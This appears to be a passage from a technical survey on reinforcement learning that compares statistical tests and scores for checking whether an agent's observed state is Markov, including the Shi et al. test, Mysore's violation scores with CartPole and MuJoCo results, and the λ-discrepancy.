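A more direct approach is to test the Markov property itself by checking whether history improves predictions. In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed what was, to their knowledge, the first valid statistical test of this kind for sequential decisions. The test uses a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a backward model, which predicts the previous state and action from the current ones.

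If the state is Markov, the errors of the two models are unrelated, so their product averages zero. The test computes this average for pairs of steps up to ten apart. It repeats this for 100 random transformations of the data so it can detect changes in the whole distribution, not only the mean. The test rejects the Markov property if the largest average is bigger than chance would explain. When the state is Markov, the product averages zero even if only one of the models is correct, so the test is less sensitive to errors in either one.

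The guarantee requires data from a fixed behaviour policy that uses only the current state, so it does not cover data from an agent that is still learning or that acts on memory outside the tested state.

Shi and colleagues also use the test to choose how much history to include. They start with one step and add one more at a time until the test no longer rejects the Markov hypothesis. They applied this to eight weeks of hourly data on glucose, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. The p-values were essentially zero for windows of one and two hours, 0.001 for three and 0.068 for four. With a threshold of 0.01, they chose four hours.

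The policy learned with the four-hour window had the best estimated value of the ten compared, at −52.6, while the one-hour policy had −90.8. But the eight-hour policy had −54.9, a small difference for six patients. Failing to reject the Markov hypothesis also does not prove that the state is Markov, and with a threshold of 0.1 the procedure would have continued past four hours.

In the Tiger problem, the procedure could stop too early. The agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears the correct side 70% of the time. Every earlier sound adds some evidence, so no fixed window is Markov. At a threshold of 0.1, the test rejected the Markov hypothesis well over half the time in almost all settings, but less often as the window grew.

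The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the Markov property as a set of hypotheses, one for each time gap. It also describes a later version of the test that uses deep generative models to handle states with many continuous variables.

### A score from causal discovery

A hypothesis test does not measure how far a state is from Markov. Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score for this. It uses PCMCI, a method for finding causal links in time series, to look for partial correlations between observations two to five steps apart. These are correlations that remain after PCMCI accounts for other variables. Each statistically significant one contributes

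(k − 1) × |correlation| × (−ln p)

to the score, where k is the number of steps between the observations and p is the p-value. The total is then divided by a constant that depends on the number of variables and the longest gap. Since p-values shrink as data accumulate, the same dependence gives a higher score in a longer recording, so the score is useful only for comparing recordings of similar length.

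The score was close to zero for CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Adding noise that was correlated over time raised the score and reduced the reward. Adding independent noise at each step also reduced the reward sharply but barely changed the score. Strictly speaking, independent noise also makes the observations non-Markov, because the average of several noisy readings can be more accurate than the latest one, so the near-zero score missed some real dependence. The score can also miss nonlinear relationships because it relies on linear correlations.

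### The 2026 Markov Violation Score

Mysore's 2026 score replaces the correlations with a comparison of prediction errors:

1. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. The forest's errors become the target for the next step. To avoid overfitting, each error comes only from trees that did not train on that data point.
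3. One linear model predicts these errors from the current observation and action. Another also uses the two previous observations and actions.
4. The score is the fraction by which the extra history reduces the mean squared error on the last 30% of the data, or zero if history makes the error larger.

A score of 0.42, for example, means that history removes 42% of the remaining error.

Mysore tested the score with noise of the form zₜ = c zₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where εₜ is fresh random noise and c sets how strongly the noise at one step depends on the noise at the previous step. The value of c ranged from 0 to 0.9. The tests covered six simulated control tasks and three actor-critic algorithms (PPO, SAC and A2C). SAC ran on only four of the tasks, so there were 16 pairs of task and algorithm. Running each pair at six noise levels with ten seeds gave 960 runs.

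In the first experiment, the agents trained on clean observations, and Mysore added the noise to their recordings afterwards. The table shows the rank correlation between c and the score, which is positive if the score rises with c.

| Task | Observed variables | PPO | A2C | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| CartPole | 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.07 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
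| Hopper | 11 | −0.64 | 0.52 | −0.72 |
| Acrobot | 6 | −0.50 | −0.47 | – |
| Pendulum | 3 | −0.76 | −0.28 | −0.76 |

The score rose significantly in seven pairs and fell significantly in eight. PPO on Walker2d showed no clear trend.

Mysore attributes this inversion to the random forest. If a trained agent moves very regularly, the forest can infer the current noise from the current observation and predict the noise that follows, so adding history improves the prediction little. Mysore expects this mainly in tasks with few observed variables, but the table only partly fits that explanation. The score rose in CartPole, which has four variables, and fell for SAC on Walker2d, which has 17.

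A falling score may also be correct in some cases. If an agent holds a pendulum perfectly still, each observation is a constant plus the noise zₜ, and the next noise value depends on the past only through zₜ. The current observation therefore predicts the next one as well as the whole history does, however large c is. So c is not a reliable measure of how non-Markov the observations are, and part of the inversion may come from the design of the experiment.

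In the second experiment, the agents trained with the noise present. Reward was significantly lower at c = 0.9 than in the clean condition for 13 of the 16 pairs. SAC on HalfCheetah fell from 8,920 to −42, and PPO on CartPole fell from 500 to 53. These results don't show how much of the drop in reward came from the correlation because, as Mysore acknowledges, the variance of the noise also grows with c, and at c = 0.9 is more than five times that of independent noise. The clean agents also appear to have trained without any noise, since PPO scored the maximum of 500 on CartPole.

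A smaller CartPole experiment gives clearer evidence because it removes information without adding noise. Mysore hid the velocities of the cart and the pole. The score for a trained agent rose from 0 to 0.42, and PPO's average reward fell from 500 to 43. When the agent also received the two previous observations, from which it could estimate the velocities, its reward returned to 500. The extra history made no difference when the velocities were visible.

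However, when the velocities were hidden and the agent acted at random, the score was only 0.002. A designer who ran the check before training would have concluded that the observations were nearly Markov.

### What the tests can miss

These tests can find a hidden variable only if it varied in the data. In the light-switch example, suppose the light was off at the start of every recorded episode and the robot never touched the switch. The state would pass every test, but the robot would fail in the first bedroom where the light was on. More exploration would help here because the robot can operate the switch, but it would not help with a variable the agent can't change, such as a partner's habits.

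The tests also differ in how many past steps they cover. The 2026 score uses the current step and the two before it, so in a T-maze with five corridor cells, the signal is no longer in that window when the agent reaches the junction. Mysore's 2025 experiments covered gaps of up to five steps, and the test by Shi and colleagues covered ten. The λ-discrepancy has no such limit if one of its estimates uses complete returns, but discounting can make a distant effect too small to measure. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 4 at the end of a 50-cell corridor is discounted to about 0.02 at the start.

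Prediction tests can also raise a false alarm, because history may help to predict something that doesn't matter, such as the position of a switch wired to nothing. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, work out exactly when hidden information affects a decision between two actions. Let δ be the extra cost of the first action over the second in a given hidden state. The expected loss from not knowing the hidden state is

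½(E|δ| − |E δ|),

where both averages are over the hidden states that are consistent with the history. If there are two equally likely states with δ = 2 and δ = 4, the loss is zero, because the second action is better in both. With δ = 2 and δ = −4, the loss is 1.

An agent usually can't calculate this loss, because it doesn't know the costs in each hidden state. Even a loss of zero doesn't guarantee successful learning. In Jong and Stone's example, the merged states share a best action, but Q-learning still chooses the wrong first action.

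### Which test suits which approach

The Markov property is a claim about predictions, so a designer who wants a Markov state should test predictions. For a fixed dataset, the test by Shi and colleagues has the strongest support, because it controls the false alarm rate. Mysore's 2026 score has no such guarantee, and is more useful for comparing two sets of observations, as in the CartPole experiment, than as an absolute measure. The score also measures prediction of the next observation only, so the designer should add the reward to the observation. The designer should also predict raw observations, since a collapsed encoder would pass a test based on predicting the encoder's own outputs.

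If only the optimal values matter, the λ-discrepancy is a better choice than a prediction test. In Hutter's example with four ground states, history improves predictions but the merged states have equal values, so a prediction test with enough data would reject the state, while the λ-discrepancy would be zero. But the λ-discrepancy uses the values of the current policy, not the optimal ones, and it can be large even when the TD(0) values already lead to the best decision, as in the ten-cell corridor of Eberhard and colleagues. Comparing the abstraction with a finer one, as Hutter suggests, checks the optimal values more directly.

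A large λ-discrepancy suggests that bootstrapping is distorting the values and that a higher λ is worth trying. In Gözel's problem, the extra cost stays at roughly a third up to λ = 0.95 and falls to about 1.5% at λ = 0.99. The improvement comes when the learner looks ahead about two to three times as long as the hidden number's influence lasts, so the best λ depends on the environment. A designer who prefers to add memory can use the step-by-step procedure of Shi and colleagues to choose an initial window length.
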